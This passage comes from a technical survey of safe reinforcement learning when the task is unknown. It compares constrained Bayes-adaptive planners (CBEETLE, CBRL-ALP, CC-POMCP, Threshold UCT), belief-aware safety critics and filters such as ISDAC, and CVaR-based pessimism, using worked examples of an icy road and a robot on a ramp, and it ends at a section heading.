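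CBRL-ALP instead lets the belief "slip" by replacing the exact new belief with a randomly chosen member of $\hat B$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, favoring closer ones. The solution is a finite-state controller, a table with one row for each pair of a physical state and a sampled belief. The agent follows this table in the real environment too. After each step it observes the next state, computes the new belief and slips to a nearby row. Each slip discards a little of the evidence or adds a little that the agent never observed.

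Lee and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the coverage of the sample: every belief that can follow from a sampled one lies within $\varepsilon$ of some member of $\hat B$. Let $\tau$ be the slack, meaning how far the limit could fall before no policy could meet it. If the limit is 100 and the cheapest policy costs 30, then $\tau = 70$. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and costs between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the optimal value $V^*_R$ and the approximate one $\hat V^*_R$ satisfy

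$$\big|V^*_R - \hat V^*_R\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\big(\tau(1-\gamma) + C_{\max}\big)\,R_{\max}}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^3}\;\varepsilon.$$

The proof fixes the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the problem into an unconstrained one with reward $R - \lambda C$. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the belief changes the value of that problem by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to the largest possible penalised reward, $R_{\max} + \lambda C_{\max}$. The optimal $\lambda$ is at most $R_{\max}/(\tau(1-\gamma))$, where the slack $\tau$ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest achievable cost. When the slack is small, a small change in cost can change the achievable reward a lot, so errors in the belief matter more.

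In practice the bound is very loose. For the chain with a limit of 50, the slack is also 50 because action 2 has zero cost, and the right-hand side is about 297,000 times $\varepsilon$. No policy in the chain can earn more than 1,000, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003. A single observation of whether the agent slipped moves a uniform belief by 0.5 on the same scale. The bound also covers only the reward value, not the cost that the agent will actually incur.

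The experiments are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues ran CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP on the chain and on a cliff problem with 24 states, and took CBEETLE's maze results from the 2012 paper. In the cliff problem, the agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 10 if it falls. The cost is 2 on the cliff or one cell away from it, 1 two cells away, and 0 elsewhere. The easier versions have one unknown slip probability for all actions, while the harder ones have a separate unknown probability for each action.

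| Problem | Unknowns | Limit | CBEETLE: reward / cost / minutes | CBRL-ALP: reward / cost / minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 100 | 355.85 / 99.64 / 1.2 | 339.77 / 91.26 / 0.1 |
| Chain | 1 | 50 | 243.54 / 50.03 / 9.7 | 289.86 / 48.37 / 0.1 |
| Chain | 2 | 50 | 237.71 / 50.10 / 16.7 | 276.01 / 44.36 / 0.2 |
| Maze | 1 | 18 | 0.93 / 17.96 / 733.1 | 0.96 / 17.92 / 41.0 |
| Cliff | 1 | 30 | −104.52 / 54.64 / 206.8 | 150.19 / 25.99 / 1.5 |
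| Cliff | 4 | 30 | −117.80 / 43.09 / 657.4 | 146.91 / 22.44 / 7.9 |

CBEETLE did better than CBRL-ALP only in the chain with a limit of 100, which no policy can exceed. On the cliff, its approximation failed: with one unknown, its cost was 54.64 against a limit of 30, and it still lost reward. CBRL-ALP stayed within the limit by taking a detour away from the edge. Lowering its limit from 100 to 30 reduced its cost from 64.75 to 25.99 and its reward only from 166.20 to 150.19.

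Comparing the two versions of the chain comes closest to measuring how much reward the agent loses by inferring the task safely. When both actions slip equally often, the agent can learn the slip probability from the action that incurs no cost. When the probabilities differ, it can learn about action 1 only by taking it and incurring its cost. Adding the second unknown lowered CBRL-ALP's reward at the limit of 50 from 289.86 to 276.01 and its cost from 48.37 to 44.36. Lee and colleagues explain that a more uncertain agent has to act more conservatively to meet the limit. That is plausible, but an optimal agent would be unlikely to leave a tenth of its budget unused when using it earns reward, so approximation may account for part of the drop. The costs in the table also don't test the constraint that the planner was solving for, because the trials used one true slip probability, 0.2, whereas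 the limit applies to the average cost over all the slip probabilities that the prior allows.

In a fourth problem, the planner's estimate of cost was far from the actual cost. An agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its cost is the cart's distance from the centre. Lee and colleagues reduced the continuous states to 256 representative ones. At a limit of 30, the planner estimated a cost of exactly 30.00, but the agent incurred 7.03. At a limit of 50, the agent incurred 30.18. The policy for the looser limit therefore came close to meeting the tighter one, and its reward was −0.51, compared with −3.19 for the tighter limit's policy. Under the tighter limit, the agent let the pole fall more often to avoid costs that it was not going to incur. The error was on the safe side here, but the method does not ensure that it always will be.

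### Tree search from the current belief

CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP compute a complete policy before the agent starts. An agent can instead plan only from its current belief, for as long as it has time. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) plans this way, but without a cost limit. Each simulation draws a task from the belief, plays out an episode in it and records the result in a tree of possible histories. Unlike in posterior sampling, the agent averages over many sampled tasks before each action. With unlimited simulations, the search converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

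Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) add a cost limit to this kind of search in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, part of the state is hidden, and a fixed unknown task is one kind of hidden state. For each action in the tree, their algorithm, CC-POMCP, keeps running averages of the reward $Q_R$ and the cost $Q_C$ that followed it in simulation. It chooses simulated actions by $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$ plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. After each simulation, it updates $\lambda$ by the usual Lagrangian rule, using the estimated cost from the current belief. When the search ends, it randomizes among the nearly tied actions so that their average cost matches the budget as closely as possible.

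CC-POMCP needs only a simulator, so it can handle much larger problems. Its main test is Rocksample, in which a Mars rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Each check of a rock has a cost of 1 and the limit is 1, so the rover has to choose its checks carefully. In the smallest version, with 3,201 states, CC-POMCP and the 2015 linear-programming method both met the limit and earned similar rewards. With 12,544 states, the older method's policy had a cost of 1.20, above the limit, while CC-POMCP's cost was 0.56. CC-POMCP also stayed within the limit with 7.4 million states, where the older method produced no result. In a version of the video game Pong that penalises leaving the centre of the screen, CC-POMCP slightly exceeded a limit of 30, and its cost was 25.36 when the limit was 20.

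Rocksample is easier than its number of states suggests. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer points out that the uncertainty about each rock is almost entirely separate from the rest, so the problem is a collection of small ones. Another reviewer objects that a search with limited time can't guarantee that the agent will respect the constraint.

In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) found a more specific fault in how CC-POMCP updates the budget after a real action. The 2018 paper describes a sound rule, which sets the new budget to the cost that the plan expects from the new belief. Its pseudocode, however, subtracts average costs and doesn't take into account what the agent has just observed. If the policy doesn't randomise, the pseudocode's update has the same form as CBEETLE's recursion for the admissible cost. In Kurečka and colleagues'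 counterexample, the limit is 0.5 and the agent's first action leads to one of two equally likely states: a bad one where a cost of 1 is unavoidable, and a good one where the agent can earn reward at an expected cost of 0.5. The bad state alone uses up the limit on average cost, so the agent must incur no cost in the good state. CC-POMCP keeps the budget at 0.5 in both states and incurs 0.75 on average. The fault matters for task inference because what the agent observes after an action often reveals how dangerous the task is.

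Threshold UCT, the replacement proposed by Kurečka and colleagues, stores the whole range of achievable trade-offs between cost and reward at each point in the tree, instead of relying on a single weight $\lambda$ on cost. After each action, the new budget is what the plan had allotted to the outcome that occurred. With enough simulations, its expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than a margin chosen in advance, however small. In a simulation of maintenance trips through Manhattan, CC-POMCP kept its average cost within the limit in 94% of configurations, compared with about 74% for Threshold UCT. But CC-POMCP did so by refusing almost all the jobs, and in some settings it collected only a tenth as much reward as Threshold UCT. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this partly to the slow convergence of $\lambda$. Their problems have no hidden task, so the results compare the search methods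 but don't show how well either one learns safely.

Even a correct budget update enforces only the limit set at the start. Ho and colleagues list CC-POMCP among the planners that can show the same self-destructive behaviour as their rover.

### Known costs, few unknowns and one prior

CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP assume that the agent knows the cost function and has to learn only the transitions. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption, arguing that learning the transitions takes so much data that learning the costs too would add little. This argument is reasonable about the amount of data but weak about safety, because the single observation that reveals a cost may be the accident. The assumption fits the icy road if skidding is a visible state with a known cost, but not the two buildings that differ only in whether the short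 corridor runs past a sensitive laboratory. The linear program does not require the cost function to be known. One can replace $C(s,a)$ with its average over the belief, as CC-POMCP does when the cost depends on a hidden state, and update the belief from observed costs as well. The agent's safety then depends on its prior about what is dangerous.

Problem size is a harder limitation to overcome. The agents in the chain, maze and cliff experiments had at most four unknown numbers to learn. Kim and colleagues left out the version of the chain with all transitions unknown, because even BEETLE, which has no cost limit, had failed to learn a near-optimal policy for it.

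Recent exact planners also keep the number of unknowns small. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) describes a planner that chooses which of two treatments each new patient should receive. The two success rates are unknown, and the belief is a count of successes and failures for each treatment. The planner maximises expected successes while limiting the chance of a false finding and requiring a minimum chance of detecting a real difference, so its constraints concern statistical errors, not injuries. There are about 1.5 million information states with 75 patients and about 70 million with 200. Baas and colleagues prove that a linear program gives the optimal policy, but they use a faster method based on Lagrange multipliers, which also bounds how far its answer could be from the optimum. For 200 patients,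 this method took about five minutes and came within 0.01% of the optimum. Its policy achieved 128 expected successes, compared with 122 for an earlier method that used a fixed penalty.

Two planners use related ideas in other settings. *Planned Restlessness* (2026) plans over posterior states for bandit problems, records the remaining budget in each state, and allows no further plays once the budget rules them out. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) keeps a belief about a fixed unknown parameter of a physical system, similar to a belief about the task, but it constrains the smallest safety margin along the path instead of the total cost. For tasks with many unknowns, researchers usually replace the exact belief with a learned one, for instance by using PEARL with an added Lagrange multiplier.

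Even a perfect solution guarantees only that the average cost under the prior stays within the limit $d$, so the cost in task $z$ can be as high as $d/p(z)$. If the agent may randomise, only a limit of zero rules out a costly action altogether. Under a limit of 1, for example, the agent can still take an action of cost 10 up to one time in ten. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' suggestion that a designer can rule out an action by removing discounting and setting the limit below the action's cost.

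Baas and colleagues show how the linear program can express stricter requirements. The probability of reaching a given record of successes and failures is the product of a factor that depends only on the policy and a factor that depends only on the prior. A limit under a different prior is therefore the same kind of linear constraint with reweighted costs, and the planner can impose several such limits at once. To protect patients against a misleading prior, they require the policy to also do nearly as well as possible under a uniform prior.

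For the car, a second prior with all its weight on icy roads would turn the averaged limit into a limit for icy roads alone, and the solution would be the mixture that earns 12.48. A family with finitely many tasks needs one such constraint for each task. Adding constraints increases computing time. When Baas and colleagues limited the estimation error separately in 25 regions of possible success rates, planning for 200 patients took more than five hours instead of five minutes. Within each region, the limit was still an average.

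## Judging each action by the state and the belief together

A delivery robot is rolling down a ramp, too fast to stop. At the bottom the ramp forks, with one branch leading to a loading bay and the other to an open stairwell. The stairwell is on the left in half of all buildings and on the right in the rest. A robot that knows which side the stairwell is on can steer the other way, but one that doesn't has a 50% chance of falling whichever way it steers. The two robots have the same position, speed and available actions, and differ only in their beliefs.

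A planner with an averaged limit could let the second robot roll down the ramp if falls are rare enough over all its trips. Li and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the agent should be safe in every state it visits, with high probability, and should judge this from its information state each time it acts. If a floor plan hangs at the top of the ramp, a robot that stops to read it can reach the loading bay without any risk. Under this requirement, an agent may need to gather information to stay safe, even when the information doesn't increase its reward.

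### A cost critic that takes the belief as input

One way to make caution depend on the belief is to give the belief to the cost critic. The critic then estimates the expected total future cost of taking action $a$ in information state $(s,b)$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation over information states:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c + \gamma\,Q_c^\pi(s',b',a')\,\big].$$

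The expectation is over the tasks that $b$ allows, the outcome of the action, and the next action $a'$, which $\pi$ chooses. The new belief $b'$ includes the outcome, so the estimate depends on what the agent will have learned by the time it chooses $a'$.

If the car believes the road is icy with probability 0.2, a fast step has an expected cost of 0.2 if the car slows down after a skid, and 2 if it drives fast for all ten steps regardless. Once the car knows the road is icy, a single fast step has an expected cost of 1. A critic that took only the physical state as input would have to give the same estimate for roads the car has found to be icy, roads it has found to be dry and roads it hasn't tried.

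The policy then learns to maximise $Q_r(s,b,a) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,b,a)$, where $Q_r$ is the reward critic and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier. With $\lambda = 20$, testing the road first is worth $16.2 - 20 \times 0.05 = 15.2$. Driving fast first is worth $18.2 - 20 \times 0.2 = 14.2$, so the car tests the road.

For a single known task, this approach is called SAC-Lagrangian, and it adds a second critic and a learned multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used it on a real four-legged robot, constraining the body's pitch to within 15 degrees and its roll to within 30. A scheduler switched between walking directions to keep the robot inside its training area. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in an hour and a half, and two of the three training runs needed no human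 help. It had no task to infer, since each direction had its own policy and critics.

Li and colleagues built PEARL-Lagrangian as a baseline by combining SAC-Lagrangian with PEARL's encoder, so the actor and critics use a sampled latent value. The constraint still limits the expected cost of a whole trajectory, so the method keeps the weaknesses of an averaged limit.

It also depends on an accurate cost critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a similar critic for agents that see only camera images. The state of the surroundings is hidden, rather than a fixed task, and the critic takes a latent state inferred from past images and actions. Earlier methods raise $\lambda$ when the critic predicts too much cost. Hogewind and colleagues found these predictions so biased that their agents never learned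 safe policies, even with the standard corrections for such bias, so they set $\lambda$ from the actual cost of each training episode instead.

With that change, their agents settled within a cost limit of 25 per episode on nearly all of six simulated navigation problems. The exception was a four-legged robot whose cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the learning rate of $\lambda$ made it much safer but reduced its reward somewhat. In another problem, the robot has to push a box that blocks its camera, so it can rely only on what it has inferred. It stayed within the limit but hardly improved its reward.

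### The probability of never violating

Li and colleagues replace expected cost with the probability that no violation ever happens. In each task $z$, a function $h_z(s)$ is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. The agent observes its value at every step as part of the context. Let $g_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. The safety value of an action is

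$$Q_h^\pi(s,b,a) = \mathbb{P}(\text{no violation at any step}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} g_t\Big],$$

where the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The probability covers both chance events and the tasks in the belief. The present state's own safety is never in doubt, because the agent has just observed $h$ and every task that the belief still allows must agree with the observation.

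Since the first factor of the product is known, it can come out in front. What remains is the same problem again, one step later and with an updated belief:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,b,a) = g(s,b)\sum_{o} P(o|s,b,a)\,V_h^\pi(s',b').$$

Here $o$ is everything the agent observes after acting (the reward, the next state and the new constraint value), and $V_h^\pi$ averages $Q_h^\pi$ over the actions that $\pi$ may take next. This equation is the self-consistency condition. The greatest achievable safety value satisfies the same equation with $V_h^*(s',b') = \max_{a'} Q_h^*(s',b',a')$ on the right-hand side.

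At the top of the ramp, the floor plan is equally likely to show the stairwell on the left or on the right, and in either case the robot can then take a branch with a safety value of 1. Reading the plan therefore has a value of $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$, while rolling down without reading it has a value of 0.5. Unlike the best policy under an averaged cost limit, the safest policy never has to randomise, because a mixture of actions can't be safer than the safest of them.

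An agent can't learn directly from this equation because it can have many solutions. If the car drives slowly forever, it observes nothing new and stays in the same information state, so the equation reduces to $V = V$, which any number satisfies. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies the equation, for every policy and every task. Ordinary Bellman updates avoid this problem because the discount makes them a contraction, so each update multiplies the largest gap between any two estimates by at most $\gamma < 1$, and repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. The safety update has no discount and can leave the gap unchanged.

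Control theorists met the same obstacle in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure despite any bounded disturbance. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that traditional solvers use a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that engineers have used these solvers on systems with at most six variables. Learning the values from experience would scale further, but it needs a contraction. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac and colleagues obtained one in 2019 by adding a discount.

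Li and colleagues do the same for information states. With a safety discount $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}^\pi(s,b,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s,b) + \gamma_h\,g(s,b)\sum_o P(o|s,b,a)\,V_{h,\gamma_h}^\pi(s',b').$$

For the car that drives slowly for ever, this gives $V = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h V$, and the only solution is $V = 1$.

The discounted value is still a probability. If an episode ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, whatever the agent did, its length would follow a geometric distribution, and $Q_{h,\gamma_h}^\pi$ would be exactly the chance that it ended before any violation. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, these episodes get longer, and Li and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy the discounted value converges to the probability that no violation ever occurs.

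Below that limit, any error in the discounted value overestimates safety, because surviving until a random end is at least as likely as surviving forever. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of a violation at each step will eventually violate the constraint, so its true safety value is 0. Its discounted value is 0.92 with $\gamma_h = 0.9$, 0.50 with $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and 0.09 with $\gamma_h = 0.999$. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant accidents. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an action that makes an accident unavoidable 230 steps later still has a value of 0.90.

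A discount closer to 1 reduces this error but also weakens the contraction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that the discount therefore controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result. In their alternative, the learner looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst safety signal recorded on the way, and only sometimes includes its own estimate of what comes after. One parameter sets how far it looks ahead, and another keeps the update a contraction. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method located the boundary of the safe states better than the one-step discounted update. Chen and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy with no hidden task, and nobody seems to have tried the method on information states.

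### How ISDAC works

Most robots cannot compute an exact belief, so Li and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). Its encoder has the same design as PEARL's, except that the context also contains the constraint values. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over a latent task variable. The agent draws a new value $\xi$ from this distribution at every step, whereas PEARL keeps one draw for a whole episode.

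Two pairs of actor and critic networks take the state and $\xi$ as input. The task actor proposes actions, with some randomness to encourage exploration, and a reward critic evaluates them. The safety actor is deterministic and learns to choose the action with the highest safety value, which the safety critic $Q_h$ estimates as a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps two copies of each critic and uses the lower of their estimates.

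After each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the safety critic's estimate towards

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g + \gamma_h\,g\,Q_h(s',a'_{\text{safe}},\xi),$$

where $a'_{\text{safe}}$ is the action the safety actor would take in $s'$. The critic therefore estimates the chance of avoiding a violation if the agent takes the proposed action once and then does all it can to stay safe. This allows bold actions as long as an escape remains.

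The task actor learns to maximise reward subject to $Q_h(s,a,\xi) \ge 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint, but only on average and only after training, so ISDAC adds a filter that works immediately. Before each step, the agent computes $Q_h$ for the task actor's proposed action. If the result is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. The filter is active in both meta-training and meta-testing.

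The encoder learns from the errors of both critics, and a further term keeps its output close to a standard Gaussian. Rakelly and colleagues trained PEARL's encoder through the reward critic alone, which they found worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. That would not be enough for safety, because such an encoder might not distinguish buildings that differ only in the stairwell's location. During meta-testing, all the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its growing context.

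### Two experiments with a speed limit

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is a standard benchmark in meta-RL. The first experiment has two tasks, running forwards and running backwards. The reward is the robot's velocity in the correct direction minus a small penalty for effort. The robot's speed must not exceed 6.0, but in both tasks the reward encourages it to run faster than that.

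In the second experiment, each task has its own target speed between 0 and 3, and the robot loses reward in proportion to the difference between its speed and the target. The speed limit is 1.5. The robot can match targets up to 1.5 without exceeding the limit, but with a target of 3, it must lose at least 1.5 units of reward at every step to stay within it. The robot trained on 100 target speeds and was tested on 30 others.

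Li and colleagues compared ISDAC with PEARL and PEARL-Lagrangian, using three random seeds, and counted the unsafe time steps in each test episode. PEARL, which has no constraint, earned a high return in both experiments but severely violated the limit. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations but didn't come close to eliminating them. ISDAC kept violations near zero with a competitive return. It did about as well as PEARL when the target speed was low, but accepted a lower return to keep violations low when the target was above the limit.

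ISDAC is clearly the better of the two constrained methods on these benchmarks, but the comparison has gaps. If PEARL-Lagrangian's cost limit was above zero, it would have left some violations even if it had worked perfectly. Li and colleagues also left out three safe meta-RL methods that adapt by updating the policy's weights, because they couldn't get satisfactory results from those methods within the allowed amount of interaction.

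### One draw instead of the whole belief

The theory evaluates actions at $(s,b)$, but ISDAC's critics and actors receive $(s,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a single draw from the belief $b$. The same draw can come from a broad belief or a narrow one, so the critic's input doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about the task. During training, the critic uses the same $\xi$ for the next state as for the present one, so its target also leaves out what the agent would learn from acting. The critic comes close to estimating how safe an action would be if the agent knew that the task was $\xi$.

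On the ramp, this estimate is badly wrong. The safety critic gives steering right a value near 1 if $\xi$ represents a building with the stairwell on the left, and gives steering left a value near 1 if $\xi$ represents the other kind of building. The filter allows the action in both cases, although the robot still has a 50% chance of falling. The robot also doesn't stop to read the floor plan, just as the robot that used posterior sampling never read the noticeboard in the lobby.

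The car is a less extreme case. Suppose its belief is exact, its critics are perfect for each known surface, and the filter requires a safety value of 0.9. When the car's belief that the road is icy is 0.2, the draw is "dry" four times in five, and the filter then lets the car drive fast. If the draw is "icy", the car drives slowly, learns nothing and draws again at the next step. On an icy road it is therefore almost certain to skid once. A critic that received the belief rather than a draw would reject the fast step and let the car use the brake test instead. Drawing at every step is still safer than keeping one draw for the whole trip, because the car slows down after its first skid.

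In practice, the networks may partly account for uncertainty about the task. Early in a task the encoder has little evidence, so different tasks can produce the same $\xi$, and a critic trained on all of them learns an average over those tasks. Giving the critics the mean and variance of the encoder's distribution, as VariBAD does for its policy, would account for the uncertainty more directly.

Earlier work on self-driving cars suggests that this remedy would be worthwhile. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that has to find out whether someone crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. The two types can move differently. Hu and colleagues computed which combinations of physical state and belief are safe against the worst plausible behaviour. They assumed that if the car considers one type very unlikely, the person never makes a move that only that type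 could make.

Hu and colleagues compared this belief-aware policy with three others. The first plans for the most probable type. The second, a contingency policy, guards against every type that is currently plausible but doesn't anticipate changes in the belief. The third, a robust policy, always guards against both types. They ran 1,000 trials of a simple version, which they could solve numerically on a grid, and 1,000 of a larger version with policies learned by reinforcement learning. The person in the larger version is an adversary trained to cause failures.

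| Policy | Simple version: failures | Simple version: mean time | Larger version: failures | Larger version: failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 31.2% | 39.5% |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Belief-aware | 0% | 4.73 s | 5.7% | 5.9% |

The policy that plans for one type resembles an agent acting on a single draw, and it failed most often. The contingency policy accounts for several types but still failed, because it plans as though it will never learn more. The belief-aware policy was as safe as the robust one in the simple version and almost as fast as the reckless one. In one run of the larger version, the adversary hid its type by switching between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car deliberately turned left, which drew the adversary into a move that revealed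 it was a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side.

### The same danger in every task

The HalfCheetah experiments could not have revealed the problem with single draws, because the danger in them does not depend on the hidden task. Within each experiment, every task has the same speed limit and the same robot body, and only the reward differs. The safety value $Q_h^*(s,b,a)$ is therefore the same for every belief $b$, and a robot that does not know its target speed can stay safe by monitoring its own speed.

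A safety critic without latent input should therefore have done as well in these experiments. Li and colleagues did not include one, so their results can't show that conditioning safety on the belief helps. The results do support checking each action over penalizing average cost. ISDAC's advantage over PEARL-Lagrangian may come from the filter, from the constraint on each action or from both, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. ISDAC's inference concerns reward, since it has to infer the target speed while a known limit restricts how fast it can go.

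A proper test would need an action that is safe in one task and dangerous in another, for example because the ground is more slippery. Changing the speed limit from task to task might not be enough. If $h$ is the margin between the limit and the robot's current speed, the robot can work out the limit from its first observation and learn what is dangerous without going near it. The icy road is harder because the car gets no such warning before it skids.

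*MESA* (2021) deals with tasks whose dynamics differ. It meta-trains a safety critic on recorded data from several environments, adapts the critic to a new environment using a small dataset collected there, and then uses it with a recovery policy while the agent learns. But someone has to collect that small dataset without the adapted critic's protection.

### A learned filter without a guarantee

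Li and colleagues' theorems concern exact safety values computed from exact beliefs. In ISDAC, neural networks approximate both, so the filter is only as reliable as those approximations. When the filter rejects an action, the agent takes the safety actor's choice without checking it, even if no action reaches $1-\delta$. The multiplier also depends on the safety critic's estimates, and bias in such estimates kept Hogewind and colleagues' agents from learning safe policies until they used real episode costs. Taking the lower of two estimates should offset some overconfidence, though Hogewind and colleagues tried similar corrections without success.

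Ganai and colleagues consider it an open challenge to verify that learned reachability values preserve the guarantees of exact ones. Hu and colleagues say their guarantee no longer holds when reinforcement learning approximates the solution. Their belief-aware policy had no failures when they computed it on a grid, but failed in 5.7% of trials when they learned it. In both cases, the person obeyed the assumption behind the guarantee. The learned version also faced a larger problem and a trained adversary, so approximation may not account for all of the difference.

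The threshold would not limit the risk of a whole episode even if the critic were perfect. The safety value is calculated as if the safety actor takes over after the proposed action, but the task actor stays in control and can propose the same action again. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a violation each time and no lasting effects. With $\delta = 0.05$, it passes the filter every time, and the chance of no violation after a hundred repetitions is 0.6%. Risk from not knowing the task builds up less, since each harmless outcome makes the dangerous tasks less likely. Ho and colleagues' rule for their rover would prevent the repetition because it adds up the risk the agent has already taken. Li and colleagues introduce $\delta$ for numerical stability, not as a risk level, and do not report the value of $\delta$ or $\gamma_h$.

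Filters with a probabilistic guarantee over a belief exist in a narrower setting. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) describes one for a robot that is unsure of its position and can locate itself by bumping into walls. One controller steers towards the goal, another gathers information, and a safety filter adjusts their commands. The guarantee covers a limited time and rests on conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds a new result using a sample of earlier ones. For example, if twenty runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the worst score among the first nineteen bounds the score of the twentieth with a probability of at least 95%. The bound holds for any shape of distribution, but the real run must come from the same distribution as the sample. For an agent that samples tasks from its belief, this is true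 only if the belief is right.

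## Being pessimistic about which task it is

A limit on average cost allows skids on ice as long as dry roads are common enough to offset them. Checking each action against the belief reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The brake test passes a 90% check because the car avoids a skid in 95% of all drives, but only 75% of icy ones. An agent could instead judge cost by the worst tasks that its belief still allows. This is pessimism, and the agent's caution depends on how much of the belief counts as "the worst".

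### Uncertainty about the task and chance within it

The brake test can cause a skid only if the road is icy, and even then the chance is 25%. One test shows whether the road is icy for the rest of the drive, but the chance of a skid in each test on ice stays at 25% no matter how many tests the car has done. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty about the task, which more data reduces, and "aleatoric" for chance within the task, which more data does not reduce.

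An agent that accounts for chance but not for its uncertainty about the task can take dangerous risks in a new task. In an experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car can take a short route through a hazardous cell that it has observed only a few times. One agent estimates the crash probability from those observations and then minimises the worst outcomes under that estimate. If it has not yet observed a crash, its estimate is zero and it finds no bad outcomes to avoid. This agent was unsafe until it had enough observations of the hazard. Another agent used the same objective but kept a set of crash probabilities compatible with the data, and it avoided the hazard throughout.

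Averaging over chance is easier to defend. Rigter notes that it suits a policy that will run many times in the same environment, where good and bad luck even out. A per-task limit on expected skids averages over chance in this way, so it is less suitable for a passenger who makes the trip once.

### The worst share of the belief

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes "the worst" precise. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the CVaR of a cost $X$ is its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

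$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the cost that only a fraction $u$ of cases exceed. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

For the car, let $X$ be the expected number of skids in each task, so that $X$ varies only with the road surface. A policy with $x$ expected skids on ice has $X = x$ with probability 0.2 and $X = 0$ otherwise. The worst 20% of cases are the icy roads, so the CVaR at that level is $x$, and limiting it to 0.1 is the same as the per-task limit. The worst 50% also include some dry roads, which lowers the CVaR to $0.2x/0.5 = 0.4x$. The same limit then allows $x$ to be as high as 0.25, which is the risk of the brake test.

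| Worst share counted | Weight given to ice | Skids allowed on ice | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 | Fast first (1/3) or test first (2/3) | 16.87 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.25 | Test first | 16.2 |
| 20% or less | 1 | 0.1 | Test first (40%) or always slow (60%) | 12.48 |

The second column of the table comes from an equivalent definition. CVaR is the highest average cost that anyone can produce by reweighting the cases, if no case's probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

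$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi X] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the car plans as if the prior probability of ice were doubled to 0.4. With finitely many tasks, a CVaR limit is therefore equivalent to a finite set of averaged limits, each under a different prior. The linear program over information states can include all of them, just as Baas and colleagues imposed limits under a second prior.

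CVaR also tightens the earlier bound on the expected cost in a single task. If costs are never negative, the expected cost in task $z$ is at most $d$ when $p(z) \ge \alpha$, and at most $\alpha d/p(z)$ when the task is rarer than that. On the road with a 1% chance of ice, the limit on the overall average allowed ten skids. Applying the same limit to the average over the worst 10% of cases allows one, and reducing that to 0.1 requires $\alpha$ to be 1% or less. The designer therefore still has to know roughly how rare the dangerous tasks are. But a small $\alpha$ never lowers the bound for any task below $d$, whereas lowering the limit on the overall average to protect a rare task also restricts the common ones. CVaR also works when friction varies continuously, since the worst 5% of values is still well defined.

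### Guarding the return against an adversary

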